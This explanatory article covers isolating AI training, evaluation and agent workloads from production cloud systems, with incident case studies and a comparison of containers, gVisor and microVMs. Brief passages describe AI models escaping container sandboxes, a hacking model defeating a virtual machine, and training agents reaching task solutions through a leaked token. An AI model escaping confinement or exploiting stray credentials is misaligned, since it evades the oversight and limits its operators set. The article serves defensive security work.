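# Isolating AI workloads from production systems, and the risks of AI agents that operate cloud resources

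## What is being isolated, and from what?

Many organisations build or adapt AI models on computers rented from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, and pay for the processing, storage and networking they use. They often keep their website, billing records and internal tools with the same provider. Isolation means arranging machines, networks, permissions and data so that problems in the AI work do not spread to these other systems.

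An *AI workload* is a computing job that prepares data for a model, executes code that the model writes, or trains, fine-tunes, tests or runs the model itself. A *production system* is a live system that real users or a business depend on, including its data and credentials. *Credentials* are the secret keys and tokens that let their holder act under some identity.

Fernhill is an invented company of forty people that sells booking software to dental clinics. Its customer database holds patients' names, phone numbers and appointments. The database is a production system, because when it stops, receptionists don't know who is coming in. Fernhill also rents a training cluster of a dozen machines with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic), on which two engineers adapt an openly available language model to answer patients' messages. An *agent* is a language model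 that runs in a loop with tools that turn its output into actions. Fernhill has an operations agent that monitors the booking service overnight, restarts whatever has crashed and adds machines when traffic rises.

### One model, from raw text to agent

In the first stage, before any model exists, data jobs collect web pages, code and documents, filter them and write out cleaned files. The quantities can be large. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six fully open models, the published training data come to 21.6 terabytes, and programs generated about ten trillion of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the pretraining text. Data jobs need broad read access, often including the open internet. At Fernhill they also read two years of patients' messages from the customer database, so production data enters the AI workload before any training begins.

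The next stage is *pretraining*, in which a model with random parameters learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting base model is generally not yet suited to practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A pretraining job reads prepared files and writes checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. The *K2-Horizon* team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that a run could go back to one after a fault, and a scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to S3, Amazon's storage service. Pretraining doesn't run code written by the model, but the K2-Horizon machines still weren't fully isolated. Other workloads shared the fleet, and the copying job needed outbound network access and a credential for Amazon's cloud. Fernhill skips pretraining and downloads somebody else's base model.

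*Fine-tuning* trains the base model on narrower data to draw out a behaviour such as following instructions. When that data is a fixed set of example answers, the job is much like pretraining in that it reads files and writes checkpoints. Reinforcement learning works differently, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek does it. The current model first works on a task in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for unvetted code, where it reads files, runs commands and inspects the output. A program then scores the attempt, for instance by running tests, and the training code adjusts the parameters to favour attempts that scored well. One job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and a single unit of the platform, made up of nearly 160 machines, serves about three million on a typical day.

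A model acts on computers well before it is released, and it may reach real services and real data. The specialist search model behind *K2-Horizon* sent queries to live web search, and the specialist tool-use model worked against a snapshot of a real database.

Evaluation works in nearly the same way, except that the attempts measure the model and don't change its parameters. An evaluation job reads test tasks and reference answers, runs the model (often in sandboxes again) and writes scores. The model must not have access to the answers, so some of the isolation is between one piece of AI work and another. Huang and colleagues use separate accounts for building task environments and for running agents in them, and they remove leftover build data so that it doesn't expose answers to the agents.

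*Inference* is running a finished model. A server loads the parameters, takes in a request and returns text. An AI workload at this stage can also be a production system, as Fernhill's message-answering model is. Patients depend on it, and it has to look up appointments in the customer database to be of any use.

Running a model as an agent adds tools to inference. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of recent emails about an event. The model searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes a file. An agent reads whatever its tools return, including text from strangers that it may wrongly follow as an instruction (*prompt injection*), and it can write to anything its credentials allow. An engineer can list in advance most of the connections for the earlier stages, but an agent's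 connections depend on the task.

### How a cloud is organised

The outermost container is the account, which AWS describes as the foundational security boundary of its cloud. The nearest equivalent in Google Cloud's *Organize resources* is the project, which a company can group with others into folders under one organisation. Resources in one AWS account are by default separate from those in another, and AWS suggests different accounts for sandboxes, development and production. Sandbox accounts give builders the most freedom and typically have no connection to company services or internal data, while development accounts get limited access to company services and to development data. Limits on resources and request rates also apply per account, so a runaway training job can use up an allowance that a live service needs if the two share an account. AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using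 accounts* lists putting unrelated workloads with data of different sensitivity into the same account as a common mistake.

Fernhill keeps two accounts. The production account contains the booking service, the customer database, its nightly backups and the operations agent. The research account contains the training cluster and a store of copied messages and checkpoints.

Inside an account, the customer sets up one or more *virtual networks*, which are private ranges of addresses with rules about which machines may connect to which and whether any of them can reach the internet. An administrator can link virtual networks in different accounts whenever a project seems to need it, so using separate accounts does not guarantee that the networks stay separate.

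The *control plane* is the set of interfaces through which customers create, change and delete cloud resources and grant permissions. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* contrasts it with the data plane, which does a service's everyday work. Creating a storage bucket is a control-plane action, while fetching a file from it is a data-plane action. This distinction matters for isolation because network rules between machines block only some ways of doing harm. Even if Fernhill blocks every connection from its training machines to the customer database, someone on those machines with the right permission could still delete the database, because that request goes to the provider's interface rather than the database's network address.

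The control plane accepts or rejects a request depending on the identity behind it. A *role* is a named set of cloud permissions that a person, program or machine can take on. Software on a rented machine usually gets the credentials for its role from the *instance metadata service*, which answers requests from inside the machine at a fixed local address. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, these credentials are temporary, and AWS replaces them automatically, with new ones ready at least five minutes before the old ones expire. Developers therefore don't need to keep a long-lived key in their code. The training organisation SANS notes that Microsoft, Google and Oracle also run metadata services.

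Datadog Security Labs' *Stealing EC2 instance credentials through the Instance Metadata Service* points out that any application on the machine can reach the service, and an intruder may use the credentials to get into other systems. According to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, a machine can have only one role, though many machines can share the same one. The role therefore has to include every permission that any program on the machine needs, and every program there, including code that a model has just written, can use all of those permissions unless somebody prevents it.

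Many large AI jobs run on Kubernetes, software that spreads work across a *cluster*. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines a cluster as a set of worker machines, or *nodes*, plus a control plane that manages them. This control plane governs only the cluster; the cloud provider's sits above it. The work runs in *containers*, packaged processes that are separate from one another but share their host's operating system kernel. Kubernetes' *Nodes* explains that containers are placed in *pods*, which run on nodes, and that a node may be a physical or virtual machine. A Fernhill training pod is therefore subject to two sets of permissions, the cluster's and the cloud account's, and both have to be set correctly.

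Published training systems divide such clusters in different ways. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a small set-up of four nodes with eight GPUs each. One node does the training and hosts the control plane of the sandbox cluster. The other three run both the copies of the model that generate attempts and the sandboxes, with one pod per attempt and 672 attempts in progress at once. Model-written code therefore shares machines with the model's own parameters. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), training and inference nodes belong to one cluster, while the programs that check answers can run on another so that checking never competes with training for GPUs or memory. Huang and colleagues separate their system for security. Their training code runs on trusted GPU servers, model-written code runs in sandboxes elsewhere, and network isolation leaves only one permitted path between them, a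 gateway that handles all sandbox requests. The other two layouts may be adequate for their purposes, but a division made for speed is weak evidence about what an intruder, or a model, could reach across it.

### Permissions, damage and ways out

*Least privilege* is the principle that each identity gets only the permissions its task requires. Fernhill's backup program, for instance, may read the customer database but not change it. Christodorescu and colleagues add that most such policies block by default anything they do not list. A team can easily grant more access than a task requires, as happened with the sandboxes in *K2-Horizon*. Engineers put an access token into the sandboxes so that they could make more requests to GitHub, a site that hosts software code. By an oversight, the token also gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents in training could find the solutions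 to their tasks.

The *blast radius* of a component is everything that its failure or compromise can damage. Fernhill's backups are in the same account as the database, so a role with permission to delete anything in that account can destroy both. AWS uses this idea to argue for keeping sensitive data in its own account, so that a breach there is limited to that data and a breach elsewhere is less likely to reach it.

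*Lateral movement* is the use of access to one system to gain access to others. For example, an intruder on a Fernhill training machine moves laterally if they find a database password in an engineer's notes and log in with it.

*Egress* is network traffic that leaves an environment. Downloading a software package generates egress, as does sending patients' messages to a stranger's server. Blocking all of it would break much ordinary programming work, so laboratories try to be selective. The *K2-Horizon* sandboxes sent their outgoing traffic through a proxy (an intermediary server) with caches for GitHub, Hugging Face (a model-sharing site) and PyPI (the main index of Python packages). Huang and colleagues set the rules for each task, so a sandbox may have access to PyPI but not to NPM, the JavaScript equivalent.

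### Two problems

The first problem is containing an AI workload that goes wrong. Someone may have broken in, or the model may be doing the damage itself, even unintentionally. Huang and colleagues report that one agent crashed a kernel with an ordinary file search, and that another filled storage with tens of gigabytes of runaway output. Fernhill's training cluster poses this problem. The cluster doesn't need access to the production account, so the company can treat any contact between the cluster and the live database, apart from the one export of messages, as a failure and design the isolation to prevent it.

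The second problem arises when a company deliberately gives an agent access to production. In May the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), together with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, issued guidance on the practice. In its notice, CISA describes agents as increasingly present in mission-critical environments and lists privilege escalation, in which an identity acquires permissions beyond those its owner intended, among the new risks. Fernhill's operations agent needs production access to do its job. If it can remove machines from the booking service because traffic has fallen, it can also remove them because it has misread a graph, and the control plane receives the same request either way. Isolation cannot separate the good uses of a permission from the bad ones, but it can still keep the agent away from things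 it doesn't need, such as the research account and patients' phone numbers.

Least privilege is also harder to apply here. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the developer of an ordinary phone app knows what it is for and can declare its permissions in advance, whereas an agent has only a plain-language request, which can change from one minute to the next. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a software-development site, which requires write access to one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions, and by then the agent may have read text from unvetted people. Standards bodies have begun to treat the two situations separately. The US standards institute NIST (2026) plans one volume of security controls for AI developers and another for organisations that use agents, a division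 similar but not identical to this one.

One problem can turn into the other. Agents in the *K2-Horizon* sandboxes did not have to break out to reach private repositories, because the engineers had passed a credential inside. The same would happen at Fernhill if an engineer, to avoid exporting messages by hand, gave a training pod a role that can read the nightly backups. The pod would still be in the research account, behind the same network rules, but it could read every patient's phone number.

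## How can an AI workload become a way into production?

In most routes from AI work into production, unwanted code runs on a *worker* (a machine or container that carries out jobs) and reaches other systems with a credential that the worker holds or can fetch. For example, a role that lets a Fernhill training pod read the production backups is harmless while only Fernhill's own code runs there, but if somebody else's code gets into the pod, it can use the role too.

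AI teams tend to make every step of this easier. They load model files published by strangers and constantly run new code, some of it an hour old and some of it written by a model. Their jobs need large datasets, so the workers have storage credentials. Oligo Security, a company that looks for attacks on running software, notes that they typically also have tokens for outside services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. GPUs are scarce and expensive, so there is good reason to let many jobs, or many customers, share a machine. In 2024 Oligo found on-demand prices at AWS of up to $858,480 a year for a single one. The people who set this up are often researchers who need an experiment to run today, and granting a broad role is the quickest way to stop the permission errors.

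### Files that run code

Python, the language of most AI work, has a built-in format called *pickle* for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function available on the machine that loads the file. A file that should contain only a model's parameters can therefore also start a program. The program runs during loading, so testing the model's answers afterwards is too late to prevent this.

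Python's documentation warns about this, but PyTorch, a major framework for building models, adopted pickle for saved models, and many published models still use it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) says the format is still a pervasive security issue. Fickling, the security firm's tool, can refuse to load a pickle that imports anything outside a list of safe functions. PyTorch made a similar restriction its default in 2025, though users can switch it off. Hugging Face scans uploaded pickles and marks the suspicious ones. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* gives the example of goober2, a model that tried to open a connection from the machine loading it to a remote address. The upload apparently came from a South Korean research network, so it may have been a security researcher's experiment.

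A *safetensors* file has a header that gives the name, shape and number type of each array, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to execute. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned an outside audit of the safetensors library from Trail of Bits. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the results allowed all three to move towards making safetensors their default format for saved models.

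Some risk remains after switching from pickle to safetensors. A model with an unusual design often comes with Python files that define it, and a user who agrees to run them is running a stranger's code. Converting old pickle files also creates a risk. HiddenLayer, a security start-up that features in *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, used a malicious PyTorch model to attack Hugging Face's conversion service, without exploiting any flaw in how safetensors stores numbers.

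Datasets raise the same problem and get less attention. When a dataset's files are oddly arranged, the publisher may supply a script that turns them into rows, and anyone who loads the dataset runs that script. Hugging Face's widely used `datasets` library supported such scripts for years, later required the user's explicit consent to run them, and dropped them in 2025. A loader can parse plain formats such as Parquet, which stores tables, without running a publisher's script. But teams also write their own loaders, and a pickled dataset is as dangerous as a pickled model.

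Where the loading script runs also matters. Fernhill's data jobs have internet access and read patients' messages, so a malicious script would run on the AI worker with the most access to production data. Fernhill could avoid this with little effort by preparing public datasets and patients' messages in separate jobs with different roles.

### Services that take jobs from anyone

If a cluster accepts code over the network, an attacker may be able to run code on it without a poisoned file. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work across many machines, and its developer, Anyscale, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. For years, open-source Ray ran jobs without checking who submitted them. Anyone who could send a request to the cluster's head machine could run code there, as Google Cloud warned its customers.

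Anyscale did not regard this as a bug. Ray's documentation makes whoever runs the cluster responsible for security and isolation around it. When outside researchers reported the missing check as a vulnerability in 2023, Anyscale disputed the report, and the official entry was tagged "disputed". Many security scanners skip entries with that tag, according to Oligo Security, so operators who relied on those scanners got no warning. Oligo also points out that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged people to make the dashboard listen on every network interface, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that Ray runs on a closed network.

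In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been using the opening for about seven months, and named the campaign ShadowRay. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which already had cryptocurrency miners or hidden remote access on them. It valued all the machines the attackers might have taken over at almost a billion dollars, which isn't an estimate of losses.

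The credentials on those workers matter more here than the stolen computing time. Oligo saw passwords for production databases, keys to Stripe payment accounts, Slack tokens and private keys for logging in to other machines. Many clusters ran as root, the user account with full control of a machine, so an attacker who could submit one job could also control the machine that ran it.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second wave of attacks through the same unpatched opening, by a different group that was active in November 2025 and possibly since September 2024. Ray's scheduler can place a job on any machine in a cluster, so the attackers used it to run their jobs on all of them. One victim had a cluster of thousands of machines. Another had a network drive attached that contained 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. The attackers found a password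 in the settings of one victim's jobs that gave full control of a MySQL database behind a production application.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also count more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Exposed servers are not necessarily compromised, and some are decoys set up to attract attackers. The growth is probably real, but the number of companies at risk must be much smaller than the number of servers.

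Three days after that report, Anyscale announced a built-in check that requires each request to carry a secret token. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) acknowledges that open-source Ray had enforced no authentication until then. According to Ray's documentation, the token is optional from version 2.52, on by default for local clusters in 2.59, and on by default for every cluster from 2.61. All users and machines in a cluster share one token, which doesn't expire. The token should keep outsiders out, but it doesn't separate one user's job from another's.

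Old installations of Ray will be around for a while. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) covers a separate flaw, which version 2.52 fixes. CISA confirmed in August 2026 that attackers were using it. Companies may struggle to find their copies of Ray, because it is often installed as one Python package among many rather than bought as a product.

Notebook servers carry much the same risk. A notebook is a web page where a researcher types code and a server runs it, so whoever can open the page can run code on the server. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, lists the notebook program Marimo among several AI tools that ship with no login. Wiz advises treating any such tool as compromised if it is open to the internet without authentication, which seems a reasonable working assumption given ShadowRay.

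### Services that run many customers' models

A hosted inference service runs customers' models on shared machines, so it has to run code from outsiders. In 2024 Wiz published tests of three AI platforms that run customers' code. The companies have since fixed the problems Wiz found, and the cases are useful mainly because they show which boundaries failed.

Wiz uploaded a private model in pickle format to Hugging Face as an ordinary user. Hugging Face would run a pickle even after its scanner had marked the file as dangerous, because so many users still depended on the format. Wiz's code ran in a pod on Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes. The boundary between the pod and its node failed because the pod could query the node's metadata service, obtain the node's credentials and then act as the node within the cluster. This gave Wiz access to the cluster's secrets. Wiz took this as proof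 of lateral movement being possible, and concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' models.

Hugging Face also hosts small applications called Spaces. Wiz found that these applications were well confined while running, but not while being built. From the build environment, Wiz could reach an internal registry of container images that other customers also used, and could have overwritten their images. An attacker could have replaced a customer's application this way and waited for the platform to run it, without having to break into the original.

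Wiz recommended configuring the metadata service so that pods can't reach it, and requiring authentication on internal registries. Hugging Face announced that it had added continuous vulnerability management and cloud configuration monitoring, using Wiz's products. The company said in a press article, reposted by CISO2CISO, that it had completely mitigated the risks, which it attributed partly to its decision to keep allowing pickle files. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion in July 2026.

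Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes an attack on Replicate, another hosting platform, which had given its pods fewer privileges. Wiz again began as a customer, this time with a malicious container. The pod had no identity in the cluster and no easy way onto the node, but it shared a network with a trusted program that passed requests to the model and communicated with the rest of Replicate. Wiz managed to send its own commands over that program's open, unencrypted connection to a central queue, which held the prompts and results of many customers. Wiz showed that it could intercept a request and change the answer.

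A worker can be dangerous without holding a credential if it can use a connection that something else has already authenticated, as Wiz did without ever obtaining the queue's password. Replicate's staff (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*) write that they knew the internal traffic needed encryption but believed the network isolation gave them time, and had missed that the two containers shared a network. In February 2024 they removed the model containers' low-level network privileges, less than 24 hours after Wiz suggested it, and by 20 February they were encrypting all internal traffic from model pods. They found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

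The third platform was SAP AI Core, on which companies train and run models with their business data. Wiz's *SAPwned* begins with an ordinary customer account and a legitimate training job, which let the researchers run their own code without exploiting anything. A network filter tightly restricted the job's access. SAP's checks rejected most of the risky settings that Wiz tried, but accepted two that let it bypass the filter. SAP had treated the internal network behind the filter as trusted. File shares with customers' code and training data required no password, and an unprotected deployment service let Wiz make itself administrator of the whole cluster. As administrator, it could read customers' credentials for AWS, Azure and SAP's own database cloud.

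Those credentials gave access to systems outside SAP AI Core. A customer with a well-secured production account could still have been exposed because it had given a key to a training service. Wiz reported the flaws in January 2024. SAP released a first fix in February, Wiz bypassed it twelve days later using two new flaws, and SAP had fixed everything by mid-May. Wiz judged that passwords on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

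Wiz returned to Replicate the following year. In the talk *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson (2025), one of the same researchers, describes how a flaw in widely used GPU container software let the team break out of its own container onto the node, where it found a password for Replicate's central queue. Replicate had repaired the boundary that failed in 2024, but a different failure led to the same shared system. Ben Sasson also describes an escape at the cloud provider DigitalOcean and advises against using containers as the only barrier.

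### Where a separation breaks the chain

At Fernhill, an engineer might download a base model as a pickle file, and loading it would run an attacker's code in a training pod. The code then obtains the machine's credentials from the metadata service. If the role behind those credentials covers only the research account, the attacker can copy the exported messages and the checkpoints. If it also covers the nightly backups, the attacker can copy the customer database from them without connecting to the database itself.

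Different separations act at different points along this path, and each leaves something open.

| Separation | Step it interrupts | Case it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only files, such as safetensors | Code runs on the worker | Hugging Face's pickle models | Services that run customers' code by design |
| A login and a closed network around job services | Code runs on the worker | ShadowRay | Bad code that a legitimate user submits |
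| No access from pods to the node's metadata service | The worker gets a credential | Hugging Face | Passwords stored in files and job settings |
| Separate networks and encrypted internal traffic | The worker borrows a connection | Replicate in 2024 | An escape onto the node |
| No production passwords in job settings | The worker gets a credential | ShadowRay's stolen database passwords | Whatever the job's own role allows |
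| Passwords on internal services | Access spreads to other systems | SAP AI Core | Services for which the worker has a valid password |
| A narrow role in a separate account | The credential opens other systems | Fernhill's backups | The research data itself |

The measures in the first two rows cost the least and Fernhill should adopt both, but it can't rely on them much. A hosting platform can't stop outside code from running, and a training team can do so only in part, since most of its work is trying unfamiliar code and models. The later steps are easier to control because Fernhill can list the systems a training job needs and block access to all others. That protection works however the code got in. SAP's experience shows the risk of relying on one strong filter with no other protection behind it.

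### Are these just ordinary cloud mistakes?

*SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI*, a press article on the SAP case, says that AI "played a minor role in the problems". This is largely right, because none of the boundaries that failed at SAP had anything to do with machine learning. Wiz calls the metadata weakness at Hugging Face a fairly common misconfiguration, and had used the same technique in a public training exercise before it looked at the company. Containers in the same Kubernetes pod share a network whatever software they run.

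Attackers don't always distinguish between AI workloads and other software either. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, which the security researchers found in April 2026. It looks for exposed Ray clusters as well as Docker, Kubernetes, Redis and MongoDB, which are general-purpose software. On each machine it takes over, it collects cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords, and it tries some of them on the next machine. A compromised Ray cluster can therefore give the worm a way into other systems.

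Wiz replies that AI services are more prone to these failures because running a model or a training job amounts to running arbitrary code. That is true, but web hosts and the services that compile and test software have also run strangers' code for years and need the same isolation, so it doesn't set AI apart as sharply as Wiz suggests. What attackers do after breaking in is better evidence of a difference. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy AI servers run by researchers. Some intruders knew the internals of LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to several model providers, well enough to extract its master key from memory. Such a gateway can hold a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so one break-in can expose many credentials. Wiz also found self-hosted AI software in 90% of the cloud environments it surveyed, so this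 exposure is common even if the flaws are old ones.

None of this literature compares AI platforms with ordinary hosting companies. Oligo, Wiz and SentinelLABS's parent company all sell security products, and they looked where they expected to find something. In *Lessons From AI Hacking* (2026), a trade-press interview, two Wiz researchers recall compromising virtually every major AI platform they targeted over two years. That record is striking, but without a similar attempt on ordinary hosting companies, it can't show that AI platforms are worse. The same researchers advise security teams to worry less about prompt injection and more about infrastructure vulnerabilities, which gives some reason to doubt that the problem is specific to AI.

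The objection seems right about the remedies, since Fernhill needs no special AI product to put a login on its notebook server or to remove a training role's access to backups. But AI workloads still seem to deserve extra attention, because the same mistake is riskier where outside code runs more often. Fernhill's booking website runs code that a colleague has reviewed, and excess permissions there may go unused for years. On the training cluster, code in the next model an engineer downloads could use them.

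## How well do containers and virtual machines confine AI code?

Ben Sasson's advice against using containers as the only barrier doesn't specify what other barriers to use. The options differ mainly in how much of the host machine the code can access. Every program depends on the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. To open a file or send data, a program makes a *system call* to the kernel. A bug in how the kernel handles these calls can give the program control of the whole machine, so stronger confinement leaves the code fewer ways to reach the host's kernel.

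### Restricted processes and containers

An ordinary process shares the kernel, the network and every file its user account can open. If a Fernhill engineer loads a malicious model in such a process, the attacker's code can read the exported messages without having to defeat any protection. The kernel can block a process from using certain files, connections or system calls, and *Sandlock* (2026) proposes confining agent-written code with such restrictions. Its design goal is a start-up time under 10 milliseconds, because a container can be too much effort for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning for coding agents, preparing an environment took an average of 23.62 seconds without containers and 88.86 seconds with them.

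However, the code still calls the host's kernel directly. According to the documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandboxing tool, such a workload is "only one system call away from host compromise". The restrictions must also fit each program, and a filter loose enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. Fitting them is hard to do for agents because nobody knows in advance which programs the model will run.

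A container adds a private file system, a separate view of processes and networks, and limits on memory and processor time, but it still uses the host's kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the paper on Amazon's small virtual machines, cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224 system calls to the kernel. Blocking many of these calls breaks software, but allowing them exposes more kernel code in which an attacker can look for bugs.

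A single kernel bug can let an attacker escape from a container to its host. UCLA's information-security office warned of one such flaw, known as Copy Fail. It affected Linux from version 4.14, released in 2017, on systems where a particular module was available. An attacker may not need a bug, since *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that leading models reliably escape containers with common configuration mistakes.

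Containers remain popular because they use few computing resources. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each agent's container used about 50 megabytes of memory when idle and 200 at its peak, so 512 of them took up 5% of a large server's memory. Huang and colleagues have run at least 3,200 containers on one machine.

Packing them so tightly makes a crash more damaging, because a kernel failure takes down every container on it. Besides the crash caused by a file search, Huang and colleagues describe one caused by an agent on a security task. The agent should have sent its attack commands to a separate target machine, but it ran them in its own container and crashed the kernel underneath. DeepSeek's platform puts its containers inside virtual machines, so a crash or an escape first affects the virtual machine's kernel rather than the physical host's.

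### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that rules out most memory errors. It answers the code's system calls itself and makes only a small, restricted set of calls to the host. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the Linux kernel, which share no code.

gVisor doesn't boot a full Linux system or reserve memory in advance, so it avoids two of the usual costs of a virtual machine. It does slow down programs that make many system calls. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) puts the extra delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and the overhead on sequential file reads at 20 to 40%. The paper treats both as acceptable because the model itself takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. This is reasonable for an agent that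 spends most of its time waiting, but a data job that reads terabytes would feel the slower reads.

Incompatibility may be the larger drawback. Code in the sandbox can use only the Linux features that the Sentry reproduces. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training sandboxes that at first used only gVisor. As the tasks became more complicated, a growing share ran into missing features and subtle bugs, and the developers moved those tasks to virtual machines. Such bugs are especially harmful in reinforcement learning, because a model can get a bad score for correct work.

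gVisor also has limits that its developers state openly. It does not stop *side channels*, in which code infers a neighbour's data from traces such as the timing of a shared processor. Nor does it protect anything that the sandbox may legitimately reach, including systems whose passwords are inside it, and the same holds for every other option here.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine gives the code its own kernel, running on virtual hardware. Even if the code takes over that kernel, it must still exploit a flaw in the processor's protections or in the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. That software can be large. QEMU, a widely used example, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and emulates over 40 devices.

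Agache and colleagues built Firecracker to do much less. It runs *microVMs*, which are small, fast-starting virtual machines with their own kernels. It has about 50,000 lines of code and gives each microVM little more than a disk, a network connection and a serial port. It relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. An attacker who took over Firecracker would still be in a sandbox that permits 24 system calls, though a flaw in KVM could let the attacker bypass it. Amazon has used Firecracker since 2018 for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs.

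The 2020 figures explain why the design spread:

| Measure | Firecracker in 2020 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Under 125 milliseconds to application code | Seconds for a typical virtual machine |
| Extra memory for each virtual machine | About 3 megabytes | About 131 megabytes with QEMU |
| Small disk reads | About 13,000 a second | Over 340,000 on the bare hardware |
| Network speed, single stream | About 15 gigabits a second | About 44 on the host |

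Disk and network speed were the weak points, and Agache and colleagues expected to improve both. The start-up figure is for a stripped-down kernel, and in their tests the standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start.

AI sandboxes built on the same design still boot quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a boot time of under 200 milliseconds for E2B, a hosted service that runs agents' code in Firecracker. But an agent's task usually needs several gigabytes of tools and libraries, and fetching them can take far longer than booting. Huang and colleagues launched 8,192 containers across ten machines. When each machine had to download complete images first, containers were slow to appear for the first 20 minutes and the job took over an hour. When the containers fetched only the files they opened, the job took about 35 minutes. The experiment used containers,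 but DeepSeek's microVMs also load their files on demand. A team that finds microVMs slow to start may do better to examine how files are delivered than to reconsider its choice of isolation.

Another remedy is to start some sandboxes before anyone requests them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a Kubernetes project that does this for agents, and recommends a fresh sandbox for each session so that nothing passes from one user to the next. Amazon calculates that if a microVM takes 125 milliseconds to create, one spare covers eight requests a second. Huang and colleagues object that with thousands of different images, preparing sandboxes early only shifts the work to an earlier time, since it still requires transferring and storing all that data.

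Memory use is the more persistent drawback. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) reports that many hosted agent platforms use microVMs because their machines serve many customers and a shared kernel is too weak a boundary. An agent is nearly idle while it waits for the model, then needs a lot of memory when it runs a tool. The host often can't detect when the tool has finished with that memory, so it stays occupied. Wu and colleagues changed the agent's software to report this, which cut memory use by 34 to 45% on six tasks and lengthened runs by 1 to 5%. As a rough indication of the overall overhead, DeepSeek's machines have each held 800 microVMs, a quarter of the figure for containers, though the two run different tasks and neither number is a hard limit.

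Kata Containers brings microVMs to Kubernetes by running each pod in a lightweight virtual machine. The Beam team adopted it, with few other changes, for the tasks that had failed under gVisor.

Virtual machines have flaws too. In July 2026 researchers disclosed Januscape, a bug that had been in KVM for 16 years. It affects *nested virtualization*, running one virtual machine inside another. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) describes a published demonstration in which a guest crashed its host. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* classed the bug as an escape vulnerability but reported no known real attacks. The bug is relevant to anyone who runs microVMs on ordinary rented cloud machines, because those machines are usually virtual already. gVisor has an advantage there because its default mode doesn't need virtualization support.

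In September 2026, Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* quoted an account of a test in which a model specialised in hacking repeatedly defeated an off-the-shelf virtual machine. A reader quoted the same tester saying the model had not managed to escape from Firecracker. One tester's result can't establish how safe Firecracker is, but it is consistent with the reasoning behind its design, which has fewer devices to attack.

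### Dedicated machines

The strongest option is a physical machine that runs only the AI workload. This removes the side channels that exist when customers share a processor. The machine still shares the network, the cloud's control plane and sometimes storage with other systems, so an attacker has to go through one of these or use a credential to reach them. Changes to the machine's firmware can also persist after a customer leaves, so the provider has to check or restore it before another customer uses the machine.

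Starting such a machine usually takes minutes, and most of its capacity may go unused. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor time they request, so giving each one its own machine would be wasteful. A sensible compromise is to share a machine among jobs that can tolerate damage from one another. Huang and colleagues can keep different users' sandboxes on separate machines, though each machine would then hold fewer sandboxes. Fernhill could do the same with its research cluster, which only two engineers use.

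### Sharing a GPU

GPUs make confinement harder because they need a *driver*, software that passes commands to the card. With ordinary containers, the driver runs in the host's kernel and serves every container that uses the card, which gives an attacker a large extra piece of privileged code to target. The virtual machines with the smallest attack surface may not support GPUs. Agache and colleagues removed GPU support from the code they started with, and Firecracker as they describe it can't attach a GPU.

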